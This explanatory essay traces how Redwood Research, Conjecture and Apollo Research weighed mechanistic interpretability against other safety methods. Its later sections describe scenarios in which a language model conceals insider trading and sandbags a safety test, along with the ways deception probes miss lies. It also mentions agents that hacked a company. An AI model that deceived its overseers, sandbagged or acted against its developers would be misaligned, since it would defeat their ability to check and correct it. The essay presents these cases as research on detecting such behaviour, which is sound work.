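The two now think they somewhat overrated the advantage of work that is easy to test. Greenblatt also wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected and now attempts too little ambitious research. One of his favourite ideas is to train a decoder for the reasoning that future models may do in numbers instead of words. This would still involve interpreting a model's internals, but without analysing the network piece by piece.

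In 2026, Redwood Research works on AI control and on evidence that models strategically deceive their developers. It also advises governments and AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, on the risk that AI agents will act against their developers. In August 2026, its chief scientist and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Redwood does not list interpretability among its focus areas.

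### The argument with Neel Nanda

On 1 December 2023, Shlegeris and Greenblatt published a long written debate with Nanda, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). It came about a year after they changed their minds, so it shows how they defended the decision, which may differ from how they reached it. Nanda agreed at the start that mechanistic interpretability was not yet useful for anything outside its own field, and the Redwood researchers agreed that it deserved some resources. The two sides disagreed about how much of a model an explanation must cover and whether simpler methods would work as well.

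Greenblatt argued that an explanation of a large model would need to account for about 99 per cent of its performance. The reason is that weak models already get most of the way to strong ones on the usual measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that guessing words by their overall frequency gives a loss of 7.0, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 has a loss of 2.1 and its stronger successor GPT-4 a loss of 2.0. An explanation of GPT-4 that performed only as well as GPT-3.5 would recover

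(7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 98 per cent

of GPT-4's performance. It could still leave out everything that GPT-4 can do and GPT-3.5 cannot, and the new abilities are the ones most likely to be dangerous.

Nanda found this compelling but did not accept the 99 per cent figure. He thought GPT-4 was better mainly because it got a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 got wrong, so researchers could study those cases directly. The Redwood researchers encouraged him to try but expected him to fail. Nanda acknowledged that he would be notably less optimistic if 99 per cent were necessary, because he pictured a model as a large collection of dull rules of thumb that interact in odd ways.

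*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discusses explanations that accounted for only part of what a model's components do. The Redwood researchers estimated that a short program doing strict induction would recover 10 to 20 per cent of what an induction head contributes. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat certain words. His students' explanation recovered 77 per cent of the head's effect on ordinary text, but a more specific version recovered only 30 to 40 per cent. Nanda thought an explanation could be useful if it covered an important part of the behaviour. He was also encouraged that models had any recognisable parts, since they might have been a complete mess.

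Nanda suggested that some of the missing performance might come from the tests themselves, because replacing one part's activity disturbs the rest of the model. The Redwood researchers saw no reason to assume this when the explanation being tested could simply be wrong. Nanda also thought superposition might cause much of the messiness, in which case better sparse autoencoders would help. The researchers called this position coherent but said it needed its own argument, because it no longer relied on existing results being good. Nanda doubted that autoencoders could reach the precision the Redwood researchers wanted.

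In the comments on the debate, Lucius Bushnaq raised a deeper problem with autoencoders. He imagined a network that draws animals. Its first half turns a request into fifty numbers, for properties such as furriness and tail length, and its second half draws from those numbers. An autoencoder trained on the second half might find a "giraffe" feature, even though that half uses only the fifty numbers. Sam Marks, another researcher, replied with an experiment done with two collaborators. They had trained autoencoders on a small language model and on the same model with random weights, and the features from the random version looked much worse. The features therefore depend on what a model has learned. But Bushnaq's animal network would probably pass this check too, because it also learned its fifty numbers.

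The Redwood researchers doubted that even much better mechanistic interpretability could show that a model was not scheming. If an explanation left out parts of the model, the scheming could be in those parts. If it covered everything, it would probably be a huge program whose pieces made sense separately but might still combine unexpectedly into scheming. They thought good results were unlikely to shift the odds by more than a factor of ten, which would reduce an even chance of scheming to about 9 per cent. Nanda was similarly pessimistic about listing all of a model's features to prove that none was deceptive, and thought this might require 99.9 per cent coverage. The Redwood researchers said that finding evidence that a model *is* scheming could be much easier, but that mechanistic interpretability would have to compete with other methods for that.

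Oliver Habryka, who moderated, suggested one such use: ask a model innocent questions and watch for activity in neurons associated with murder or deception. The Redwood researchers answered that a probe would do this better, and that nobody would have to identify neurons or features first. Nanda agreed that a probe was the obvious first thing to try, though he would trust a feature from an autoencoder somewhat more if researchers could find one. The Redwood researchers were willing to support mechanistic interpretability while it still lagged behind other methods, provided that researchers eventually compared it with them seriously.

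Nanda was more willing than his opponents to pursue research that looked promising before he could say exactly how it would help. They accepted that research could begin without a detailed plan, but wanted either measurable progress on some task or a clear argument that it would eventually be useful. The debate ended without agreement. Nanda had once hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models, but he later lowered his expectations. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he described mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many, with a "high chance of medium big deal".

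## Conjecture, a company funded by investors that made a similar turn

Conjecture, a company funded mostly by investors, left interpretability within a few months of Redwood doing so. Its case therefore helps show whether Open Philanthropy's influence is needed to explain such a change. The comparison is imperfect because Conjecture also spent much of its first year trying to win over philanthropists.

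### A company meant to pay for research

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture in London in March 2022 with five employees. Most of the team came from EleutherAI, an online collective that had built open language models. Conjecture (2022) announced the company's launch on 8 April and said its backers included Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; Arthur Breitman; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The company did not say how much it had raised. The anonymous critics of Redwood, who published a similar assessment of Conjecture in June 2023, put the total for 2022 at roughly $10 million, most of it commercial investment.

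The founders thought a company could raise money faster than a charity, choose investors who supported its mission and offer researchers security for years. They kept complete control of the company. It had no product yet, but in the comments on *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* it listed interpretability tools among several things it might sell.

Conjecture started with three research directions. One was "scalable mechanistic interpretability". Conjecture wanted to spend less effort than Olah had on individual circuits and more on insights that would carry over to models with many billions of parameters. One idea was to train a language model to label another model's neurons. The other two were the history and philosophy of alignment research, and new ways of thinking about language models. Conjecture expected powerful AI soon. It considered itself closest in spirit to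 Redwood among the existing safety organisations.

### The polytope lens

Conjecture's first large interpretability project dealt with neurons that have several unrelated meanings. Many researchers hoped to get around these by studying directions, which are fixed combinations of neurons. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) showed in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that activity in the same direction can lead to different classifications at different scales. When they scaled up InceptionV1's internal activity for a picture of a cougar without changing its direction, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

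A small invented network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, a and b, and its output is

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(a + b − 1).

At a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, only the first neuron is active and the output is 0.2. Tripling both inputs keeps their direction but activates the second neuron, so the output becomes 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, seven times as large.

Each neuron in this network is active on one side of a line across the plane of possible inputs. The two lines divide the plane into four regions, and in each region the network follows one simple formula: a − b, a + b − 1, 2a − 1 or 0. Such flat-sided regions are called polytopes. Each polytope has a code, with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. The network usually transforms inputs in similar ways in polytopes whose codes differ in only a few places, so the team proposed groups of neighbouring polytopes as the basic unit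 of meaning.

The team tested three predictions.

- Groups of similar codes should have a single meaning. Most did. One group in GPT-2 small, for example, collected terms for patients in medical trials. But directions found with a standard method also had mostly single meanings, so this result gave little reason to prefer polytopes.
- Polytope boundaries should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They were, but only in a trained network, and the difference was small. It grew towards the output.
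- When researchers scale a network's activity up or down, its answer should change where boundaries are dense. This was only partly true, because the answer often changed in regions with few boundaries.

The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Black and colleagues were not sure the approach's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Conjecture (2022) was harsher in a retrospective of 23 November 2022, calling the current practical use of polytopes "negligible" because the work had not enabled researchers to do anything new. The company also regretted how long it had spent polishing the paper, and concluded that most of its efforts in its first eight months, including those outside interpretability, had made no meaningful progress on alignment.

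By then the interpretability team had switched to running short experiments and publishing quickly. The company thought the team had learned more in the last two months than in the previous six.

### Recovering hidden features from artificial data

One of the quick publications became Conjecture's most influential interpretability work. In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which tested whether a simple sparse autoencoder could separate features that a network had squeezed into fewer dimensions than there were features. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers made artificial data whose features they knew.

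1. They drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions. These were the true features, two for every dimension.
2. For each data point they switched on about five features, gave each a random strength and added them together. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.
3. They trained the autoencoder on the sums alone, then compared the directions in its dictionary with the true ones.

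To score a dictionary, they found the closest learned direction for each true feature and averaged the results:

score = (1/512) · Σ_i max_j cos(g_i, d_j).

Here g_i is a true feature and d_j is a learned direction. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way, so a perfect dictionary scores 1.

The autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely over a wide range of settings, with the sparsity penalty λ from about 0.03 to 0.3 and the dictionary one to eight times the necessary size. This slightly surprised the team, because training rewards an accurate copy and few active entries but doesn't directly reward finding the true features. When the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder made accurate copies out of the wrong features.

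The results were much weaker on a real language model with six layers and 31 million parameters, where the team had to judge the dictionaries by indirect signs. In the artificial data, some dictionary entries went unused once there were more entries than features, and dictionaries of different sizes agreed if they were large enough to hold all the true features. On the language model, every entry was used even in the largest dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes often disagreed. The team suggested very tentatively that the model might pack more than 100,000 features into 256 dimensions. At that rate, extracting the features of the largest models could cost more than training them.

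Sharkey later regretted publishing that number, which many readers took too seriously, and strongly suspected that the team had not trained the autoencoders long enough. In April 2023, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* reported that results from a tiny language model looked much more like those from the artificial data.

Other researchers soon took up the method. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so a team that repeated the artificial-data experiment in June 2023 wrote and released its own with *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had already repeated the experiment by then. Under Sharkey's supervision, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues extracted features that were easier to interpret than single neurons (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2024). Anthropic published its own detailed demonstration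 on a one-layer language model in October 2023.

In a review posted beneath the original report, Sharkey estimated that the report had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. Anthropic's researchers described the early reports as independent of their own work, so the method would probably have appeared soon anyway. Sharkey thought the episode partly justified Conjecture's policy of publishing rough results quickly, since two teams had built on these at the same time.

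Sharkey's review also listed weaknesses in the method. The sparsity penalty makes an autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present. A reader illustrated this with a single feature of strength 2. If the autoencoder outputs x and the loss is (2 − x)² + x, the loss is lowest when x is 1.5. Sharkey also suspected that the features were too fine-grained and were not the ones the network uses.

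*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later gave more reason for caution. It reports similarly interpretable features from random and trained models of various sizes, contrary to the experiment that Sam Marks described in the debate with Redwood. If this finding is right, a feature that looks meaningful to people may reveal little about what a model has learned. Researchers still use artificial data to find where autoencoders fail, and *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a benchmark built for this purpose.

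### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture had begun to change direction before any of these follow-ups appeared. *Conjecture: 2 Years* (Leahy, 2024) dates the first ideas for the company's next programme to late summer 2022, before it had published either the polytope paper or the autoencoder report. On 25 February 2023, Conjecture announced the programme in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) as its new primary safety proposal.

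Conjecture aimed to build "boundable" systems, meaning systems whose builders can predict the limits of what they will be able to do and make sure that they stay within them. Ordinary language models are not boundable. For example, people discovered many of GPT-3's abilities only long after its release. Conjecture wanted to keep AI within roughly human abilities by copying the steps of human reasoning, so that a chess program would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It planned to do this without simulating brains, using any mixture of neural networks and ordinary software that followed the same reasoning and did nothing unexplained in the background.

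Conjecture used "Magic" to mean computation that works although nobody understands how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability start with a finished network, which is nearly all Magic, and try to explain it. In cognitive emulation, developers would build a system from parts they understood from the start, use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it remained. Conjecture acknowledged that this would be a slower way to reach powerful AI and that a careless or malicious user could still do harm with such a system.

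The announcement contained almost no technical detail. Conjecture explained that most other AI developers were racing to build the most powerful and general systems they could. Conjecture's policy from the beginning had been to keep research private unless an internal review cleared it for publication.

Readers on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, asked for a concrete research path. One thought the proposal sounded like a wish, because anyone who knew how to build understandable, humanlike systems would already have solved much of the alignment problem. Another guessed it meant a lot of mechanistic interpretability, breaking language models into parts until little Magic was left. Others pointed out that researchers had tried for decades to build AI from understandable parts and that deep learning had worked far better. In June 2023 the anonymous critics noted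 that Conjecture had not answered these questions.

Conjecture gave a partial answer the next month in *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023). The company planned to train language models for narrow, predictable tasks, use them sparingly and combine them with ordinary software into workflows that people could read and edit, with a person involved throughout. In 2024 Leahy said the company was using fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), synthetic data and surrounding software to make each building block perfectly accurate.

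Very high accuracy matters in such a design because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time.

These descriptions make the proposed architecture fairly clear, but they do not include experiments showing that it can do difficult work. They also leave a safety gap, because the language models inside the building blocks are still black boxes, although small and specialised ones. People would understand how the models fit together but not how each one works.

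### Products and campaigning

Conjecture had already announced a product team and a separate brand, Lemma Labs, in its 2022 retrospective. In early 2023 it released Verbalize, a transcription tool. A year later Leahy wrote that Conjecture had 20 people, was "all in" on cognitive emulation and was working with its first enterprise customers. He listed interpretability among the things the company had tried before, and described that period as "many months of dead ends".

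The turn to public advocacy also began in 2022. The founders at first doubted they could do much to coordinate AI developers, but they had changed their minds by November, partly because other safety groups were more willing to cooperate than expected. In February 2024, Leahy reported having advised politicians, appeared on television and hosted an international conference in Japan. Leahy and Alfour also helped write The Compendium, a long 2024 essay on how advanced AI could lead to human extinction.

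Much of the campaigning takes place through ControlAI, a separate group led by Andrea Miotti, who previously worked on policy at Conjecture. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit developing superintelligent AI. Its website covers a December 2025 call by scores of British parliamentarians to regulate the most powerful systems. It also comments on the conduct of AI companies. In August 2026, for instance, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) criticised OpenAI over a report that it had dismantled the team responsible for judging whether its models were too dangerous.

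There is little public sign of new research or products from Conjecture in 2025 or 2026, though it may still be working, since it has always kept much of its research private. In December 2024 it published a roadmap for "Cognitive Software" and tutorials for Tactics, a product people could use to build simple games and web applications. Its research page still led with cognitive emulation and the roadmap in February 2025, and the roadmap was still the newest article listed on its website in July 2026. Leahy remains a prominent campaigner. In *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, an August 2026 interview with Ashby (2026), he argued that superintelligence should be illegal everywhere because it would be an adversary to whichever country built it.

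### What the comparison with Redwood can show

Conjecture's turn shows that a safety organisation could leave interpretability in 2023 without Open Philanthropy as its main funder. Open Philanthropy may still have influenced Redwood, and Conjecture was itself subject to some philanthropic influence. When its leaders needed more money, they first approached the established alignment funders. According to the Conjecture retrospective, this took much longer than they expected, and they spent several months making their research easier for funders to assess, which slowed the research down. They wished they had built products and courted venture capitalists earlier. Shortly before the retrospective was published, FTX had collapsed, which damaged one of the field's main sources of money and one of Conjecture's own backers.

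Conjecture therefore differed from Redwood, whose leaders do not cite a shortage of money as a reason for their change. Conjecture still believed in principle that the field should try many approaches, but with limited funds it decided to concentrate on one agenda. The lack of money is a better explanation for the decision to narrow its work than for the agenda it chose. In November 2022 the company still expected mechanistic interpretability to be part of the combined agenda, but three months later it presented cognitive emulation instead.

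Commercial pressure may have affected that choice. Leahy argued in 2024 that businesses wanted AI that carried out instructions reliably, as cognitive emulation promised to do. The first enterprise customers he reported came about a year after the announcement, so revenue from them cannot have caused the change, though the prospect of revenue might have. Being a company did not in itself rule out interpretability, which had been on Conjecture's original list of possible products.

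The founders' beliefs probably mattered more, especially since they controlled the company. They expected powerful AI soon and thought alignment research had to move much faster than ordinary science. By that standard, a method that might take ten years to mature is a failure even if it makes steady progress. They also thought that training ever more powerful black boxes was inherently dangerous. Someone who believes this has good reason to work on a different kind of AI, or on a ban, even if interpretability is going reasonably well.

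Redwood and Conjecture also did not test interpretability independently. They worked at the same time, with similarly limited models, and both drew on Anthropic's ideas about superposition. If the field was simply at an early stage in late 2022, both would have found it discouraging.

Conjecture's move away from interpretability is weaker evidence against the field than Redwood's. Redwood's explanations had scored badly on a test it devised itself, whereas Conjecture had one disappointing framework and one promising method that it had barely tried on real models. The anonymous critics rated Conjecture's research as a whole below the standard of a workshop paper. Conjecture called their assessment a hit piece but agreed that its output had been weak. A defender replied that the autoencoder report, which about three people had produced in two weeks, had already led several independent researchers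 to change direction. Many of Conjecture's interpretability researchers left after the turn to cognitive emulation. Sharkey, one of them, co-founded Apollo in 2023 and continued to work on sparse autoencoders.

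## Apollo Research's founding plan and what its interpretability team found

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who wrote Conjecture's sparse autoencoder report, were among the eight people who launched Apollo Research in London in May 2023. Millidge soon left for another opportunity, but Sharkey and Braun stayed, so Apollo inherited Conjecture's most promising line of interpretability research.

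### The plan of May 2023

Hobbhahn and colleagues built their plan around deception, by which they meant a misaligned model appearing aligned and hiding its misalignment from the people overseeing it. They considered this a crucial step in many catastrophic scenarios. They also expected good detection tools to help with other safety research, because researchers could test whether a training method made a model less deceptive.

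The behavioural arm would divide deception into parts that are safer to test, such as whether a model has goals, can work out what would further them and understands its own situation. The interpretability arm planned to work on a new method for finding structure in a network without labelled examples and to continue existing work on superposition. The founders also wanted to try interpretability tools on problems with known answers, such as finding a backdoor or recovering an algorithm that someone had encoded in a network's weights.

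The founders separated the two arms because interpretability did not yet work well enough on the strongest models. They hoped to combine them later into one set of tests for auditing AI companies' models. They promised that if their tools proved inadequate for auditing, they would make that widely known and argue against releasing potentially dangerous models.

Early interpretability experiments had looked promising, but the founders could not tell whether the methods were robust or would work on larger models. Their main priority was to scale up the experiments so that they could "fail fast". They had enough money to start but were $1.4 million short for the first year. When Apollo Research began hiring later in 2023, it planned to make one to three offers for interpretability and two to four for evaluations.

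### The Local Interaction Basis

The new method became the Local Interaction Basis. Its theory is set out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour. With ReLU neurons, for instance, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. This freedom, called degeneracy, makes the weights and activity misleading guides to what the network computes. The researchers hoped that removing degeneracy would make the network's real structure easier to see.

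In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues considered two explanations for why single neurons are hard to interpret. A network might have more features than dimensions, as superposition implies, or it might have no more features than dimensions but represent them along directions that do not line up with the neurons. They tested the second explanation because it was simpler. Apollo's work on sparse autoencoders assumed the first.

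The method looks for better directions in three steps.

1. Researchers record a layer's activity on many inputs and find its principal components, the directions along which the activity varies most. They drop directions with almost no variation and rescale the others to vary equally.
2. Working backwards from the output, they measure how strongly each direction affects the next layer. They drop directions with no effect and rotate the others so that, as far as possible, each one affects only a few directions in the next layer.
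3. They calculate how strongly each remaining direction influences each direction in the next layer, draw the result as a graph and search it for modules, which are groups of directions that mostly interact with one another.

Suppose a layer has three neurons. Two always have equal activity, and the next layer ignores the third. Step 1 removes the difference between the two equal neurons because it never varies, and step 2 removes the third neuron because it has no effect. The one remaining direction contains everything the layer contributes to the output.

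To measure influence, the researchers used a technique called integrated gradients. If a direction has activity f and its effect on the next layer is F, its influence is

f · ∫₀¹ F′(αf) dα,

which multiplies the activity by the average slope of F between zero and f. If F(z) = z² and f = 3, the slope at the end is 6, which would suggest an influence of 3 × 6 = 18. The average slope is only 3, giving an influence of 9, which is exactly how much the activity adds to the output.

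The researchers compared their directions with plain principal components, which step 1 alone produces. They started with small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Earlier researchers had found that such models do this by representing the numbers as waves of several frequencies, so good directions should each carry mainly one frequency.

The results for five such models were mixed. In the middle layer, about 14 of the principal components did nothing relevant, compared with 3 of the new directions. The new directions also had sparser connections across the attention layer in all five models, but across the neuron layer in only three. They carried single frequencies no more reliably than principal components did. The search for modules separated the frequencies well in one model, which the researchers said they had cherry-picked, and less clearly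 in the others.

The method worked best on small networks that sort photographs into ten categories, six of animals and four of vehicles. In each layer it found one direction that almost entirely separated animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several. As a check, the researchers set that direction to its average value for the correct group, which raised one network's accuracy across the ten categories from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. The networks kept their accuracy with only 25 connections between each pair of layers. However, they were poor classifiers, only slightly better than a simple statistical model working directly on the pixels.

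The advantage mostly disappeared on GPT-2 small. The four most important directions in a middle layer tracked a word's position in the text, but the researchers could make little sense of most others. One direction responded most strongly to the beginnings of surnames and brand names, such as "Tupperware", but also to text that did not fit this description. Principal components were about as easy to interpret. With either set of directions, the researchers could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the connections in a layer before the model's loss rose by 0.1, which they considered a fairly large increase. The remaining connections were still too dense to follow.

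Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that their basic assumption was wrong for language models, which may well have more features than dimensions. That would fit the superposition hypothesis, and they also found the features from sparse autoencoders easier to understand. But the test on GPT-2 small was limited, because step 2 used only 500 stretches of text. When they used 50,000 on a language model with a million parameters, the new directions had consistently sparser connections than principal components in the attention and neuron layers. They did not repeat the larger test on GPT-2 small, because even a similar improvement there would have left the graph too complicated for their purposes. The negative result is therefore evidence against this method, and probably against its assumption, but it is not much evidence about whether other methods could work.

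### Autoencoders that preserve a model's predictions

Apollo's other line of research gave better results. A standard sparse autoencoder is trained to copy a layer's activity as accurately as possible, whether or not the rest of the network uses it. If one direction varies a lot but later layers ignore it, while another varies only slightly but determines the next word, the autoencoder reduces its error more by copying the ignored direction well.

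Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed what the autoencoder learns to preserve. They inserted its output into the language model in place of the original activity, ran the remaining layers and compared the model's predictions with its usual ones. The language model's own weights stayed fixed. Training minimised

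KL(new predictions, original predictions) + λ · (sum of the feature strengths),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. As in a standard autoencoder, the second term keeps most features switched off.

An autoencoder trained this way could reproduce the model's predictions by a different route, perhaps by using later layers in a way the model normally does not. This seems to have happened, because the activity in later layers differed substantially from the original, and two training runs with different random starting points learned quite different features. The researchers therefore trained another version that was also penalised for changing the activity of any later layer. Its features were much more consistent between runs, and the later activity stayed about as close to the original as with a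 standard autoencoder.

The researchers compared the three kinds of autoencoder at a middle layer of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. Each autoencoder started with 46,080 dictionary entries, many of which went unused. They picked one autoencoder of each kind so that all three raised the model's loss, normally 3.139, by similar amounts.

| What the autoencoder learned to preserve | Average features active at once | Dictionary entries in use | Increase in the model's loss |
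|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's own activity (standard) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activity | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard autoencoder needed about two and a half times as many active features as the one trained on predictions to perform equally well. With equal numbers of active features, both new kinds raised the loss by less than 45 per cent as much as the standard kind. The new kinds took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the standard method more data or a larger dictionary did not noticeably narrow the performance gap.

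Fewer features would help little if people could not understand them, so the researchers tested how interpretable the features were. One language model described each feature based on text that activated it, and another used that description to predict the feature's activity on other text. On this rough measure, the features trained on predictions and later activity were at least as interpretable as the standard ones.

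These results suggest that a standard autoencoder uses much of its dictionary for patterns in the text that matter little to the model. Braun and colleagues found a direction representing one such pattern, which the standard autoencoder reproduced faithfully and the version trained on predictions and later activity did not. But even the best of the three autoencoders in the table raised the model's loss by 4 per cent, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had argued that small gaps in performance could hide a model's most important abilities. Finding the new features also didn't show how the network's weights produce them, which was Sharkey's broader complaint about autoencoders.

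### Decomposing the weights

Apollo intended its next method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, to answer that complaint. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey told Filan that the method combined two lines of thought. Sharkey had kept noticing problems with autoencoders while working on them, and Lucius Bushnaq had been looking for a better foundation for breaking networks into parts. The theory behind the Local Interaction Basis was still useful, because the new method also looks for weights that can change without affecting the output.

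A network may store the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over many neurons in several layers. Removing exactly those weights would change the network's answers about the sky but not its other answers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tried to divide a network's weights into components of this kind, with three aims.

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
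- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little of the network's machinery as possible.

All three are necessary. Sharkey explained to Filan that treating the entire network as one component would be faithful and need only one component per input, but wouldn't help anyone understand the network better. A neuron-by-neuron description would also be faithful, but it would be much longer than necessary, and many of its parts would have several unrelated meanings.

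Write θ for the list of all the network's weights and P₁ to P_C for the components, each of which is a list of the same length. In outline, training minimises

mean of (θ − P₁ − … − P_C)² + α · D(full output, output from the top k components) + β · (total rank of the active components).

D measures the difference between two outputs, and α and β set the weight of each aim. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, so a non-zero matrix is simplest when its rank is 1. Rank changes in whole steps, which makes it hard to train on, so the researchers used a smooth approximation.

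For the middle term, they run each input through the network twice. After the first run, they estimate how much each component affected the output, based on how sensitive the output is to small changes in the weights. They then keep only the k most important components, run the network again and adjust those components to bring the output closer to the original. k is an average over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others.

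The smallest model they tested shows what the method should find. It takes five inputs, most of them zero at any time, compresses them into two numbers and tries to recover all five:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The matrix W has two rows and five columns, one column for each input. After training, the columns point to the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. In an example with rounded, invented numbers, each column has length 1.2, every entry of b is −0.45, and only the first input is on, at strength 1.

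- The output for the first input is 1.2² − 0.45 = 0.99, which is nearly right.
- For the two neighbouring inputs, the sum is 1.2² × cos 72° − 0.45 = −0.01, which ReLU sets to zero.
- For the other two inputs, the sum is well below zero, so ReLU sets it to zero as well.

Replacing the other four columns with zeros would not change the output. The natural components are therefore five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros everywhere else. They add up to W, each has rank 1, and only one of them affects the output when one input is on. Standard matrix factorisation methods could not find them, because those methods yield at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

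The method found all five. The cosine between each true column and the closest learned one averaged 0.998, where 1 means the same direction, but the learned columns had only 89 per cent of the correct length. On a larger version with 40 inputs and ten dimensions, the cosine was 0.996 and the length 94 per cent. The method succeeded on the smaller model only after the researchers changed how they estimated the importance of components.

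They then tried a harder problem, in which a network with 50 neurons learns to compute x + ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs. There are too few neurons for each input to have its own, so the calculations have to share neurons. The method still found a component for each of the 100 calculations. In a check inspired by Redwood's causal scrubbing, the researchers switched off half the components at a time. The output changed only slightly when they kept the components responsible for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they removed those components. Some components also performed part of a second calculation. This happened more often when the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two layers, though the method still mostly worked.

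A larger dictionary lets an autoencoder split its features into ever finer ones, and Sharkey had suspected since his time at Conjecture that the features were already too fine-grained. Parameter decomposition has the advantage that it cannot keep adding components in this way, because they must add up to the original weights. If a layer performs a single simple transformation, one component is enough to describe it.

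Braun and colleagues said the method was suitable only for toy models. In the worst case, the computation it required would grow with the square of the number of weights. GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights, and the square of that is about 7 quadrillion. They thought more efficient versions were possible, and that applying autoencoders to every layer of a network might require just as much computation.

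A bigger difficulty was that the method often needed extensive tuning to find the correct components. Sharkey told Filan that the team chose k by searching for the value that gave those components, which they already knew because they had built the models. Nobody knows the correct components of a real language model, so a method for real models would have to work without that knowledge. Sharkey hoped that later versions would remove k.

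The method's estimates of importance can also be wrong. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one word, slightly changing the weights that direct it there makes almost no difference. The method may then rate those weights as unimportant, even though removing them entirely would change the answer.

Filan raised another problem, using a car as an example. The method might treat the steering wheel and the speedometer as one part, because both are in use whenever someone drives. Sharkey answered that it could separate the engine from the brakes, because removing the brakes makes no difference until the driver needs them. He agreed that researchers would have to examine all the situations in which two parts might behave differently. This is hard to do in safety work, where researchers most want to find mechanisms that a model rarely uses.

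### Probes for deception

While parameter decomposition was still limited to toy models, Goldowsky-Dill and other members of the team tested whether existing tools could detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about 800 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained several kinds of probe, including three that use a model's activity in different ways.

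- A difference-of-means probe subtracts the average activity on honest examples from the average on deceptive ones, and measures how far new activity points in that direction.
- A logistic regression probe learns whichever weights best separate the two groups.
- An autoencoder probe uses the features of a sparse autoencoder in place of the raw activity.

Logistic regression can account for noise, which a difference of means cannot. If one neuron differs greatly between the two groups on average but varies widely, while another differs less but very consistently, logistic regression can learn to rely more on the consistent one.

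The researchers tested the probes on two situations unlike their training examples. In one, the model conceals its insider trading. Apollo's evaluations team had developed this scenario for the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit to show that a language model could deceive its users under pressure. In the other, the model deliberately does badly on a safety test, which researchers call sandbagging. Logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive responses from transcripts that had nothing to do with deception. The probes differed less in how well they distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones.

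This result supports the argument for plain probes that Redwood's researchers had made in their debate with Neel Nanda. It comes from only one model and a few scenarios, but it was unwelcome for a team that had put so much work into autoencoders.

Apollo Research's *18-month update*, published in December 2024 before the study appeared, reached the preliminary conclusion that probes could be one layer of protection among several but were not reliable enough on their own. One reason for caution is that deception may be rare in normal use, and false alarms are a problem for any detector of rare events. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a model's million responses are deceptive, and that a probe catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one honest response in 50. It would raise about 20,000 false alarms, or more than 200 for every deception it caught.

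*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) gives more reasons for caution. It tests eight probes, including one of Apollo's, on models playing characters who contradict the facts. It also notes that many probes described as deception probes are trained on examples of lying, which makes them lie detectors. This matters because a model can mislead people without saying anything false, for instance by leaving out an illegal tip when it explains a trade.

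*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that lie detectors often fail on new kinds of lies, especially when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. Linear probes can also confuse lying with negation, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produce similar activity. These findings concern probes in general, but they matter for Apollo's auditing plan because an auditor cannot know in advance how a model will deceive.

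### What the team would have done differently

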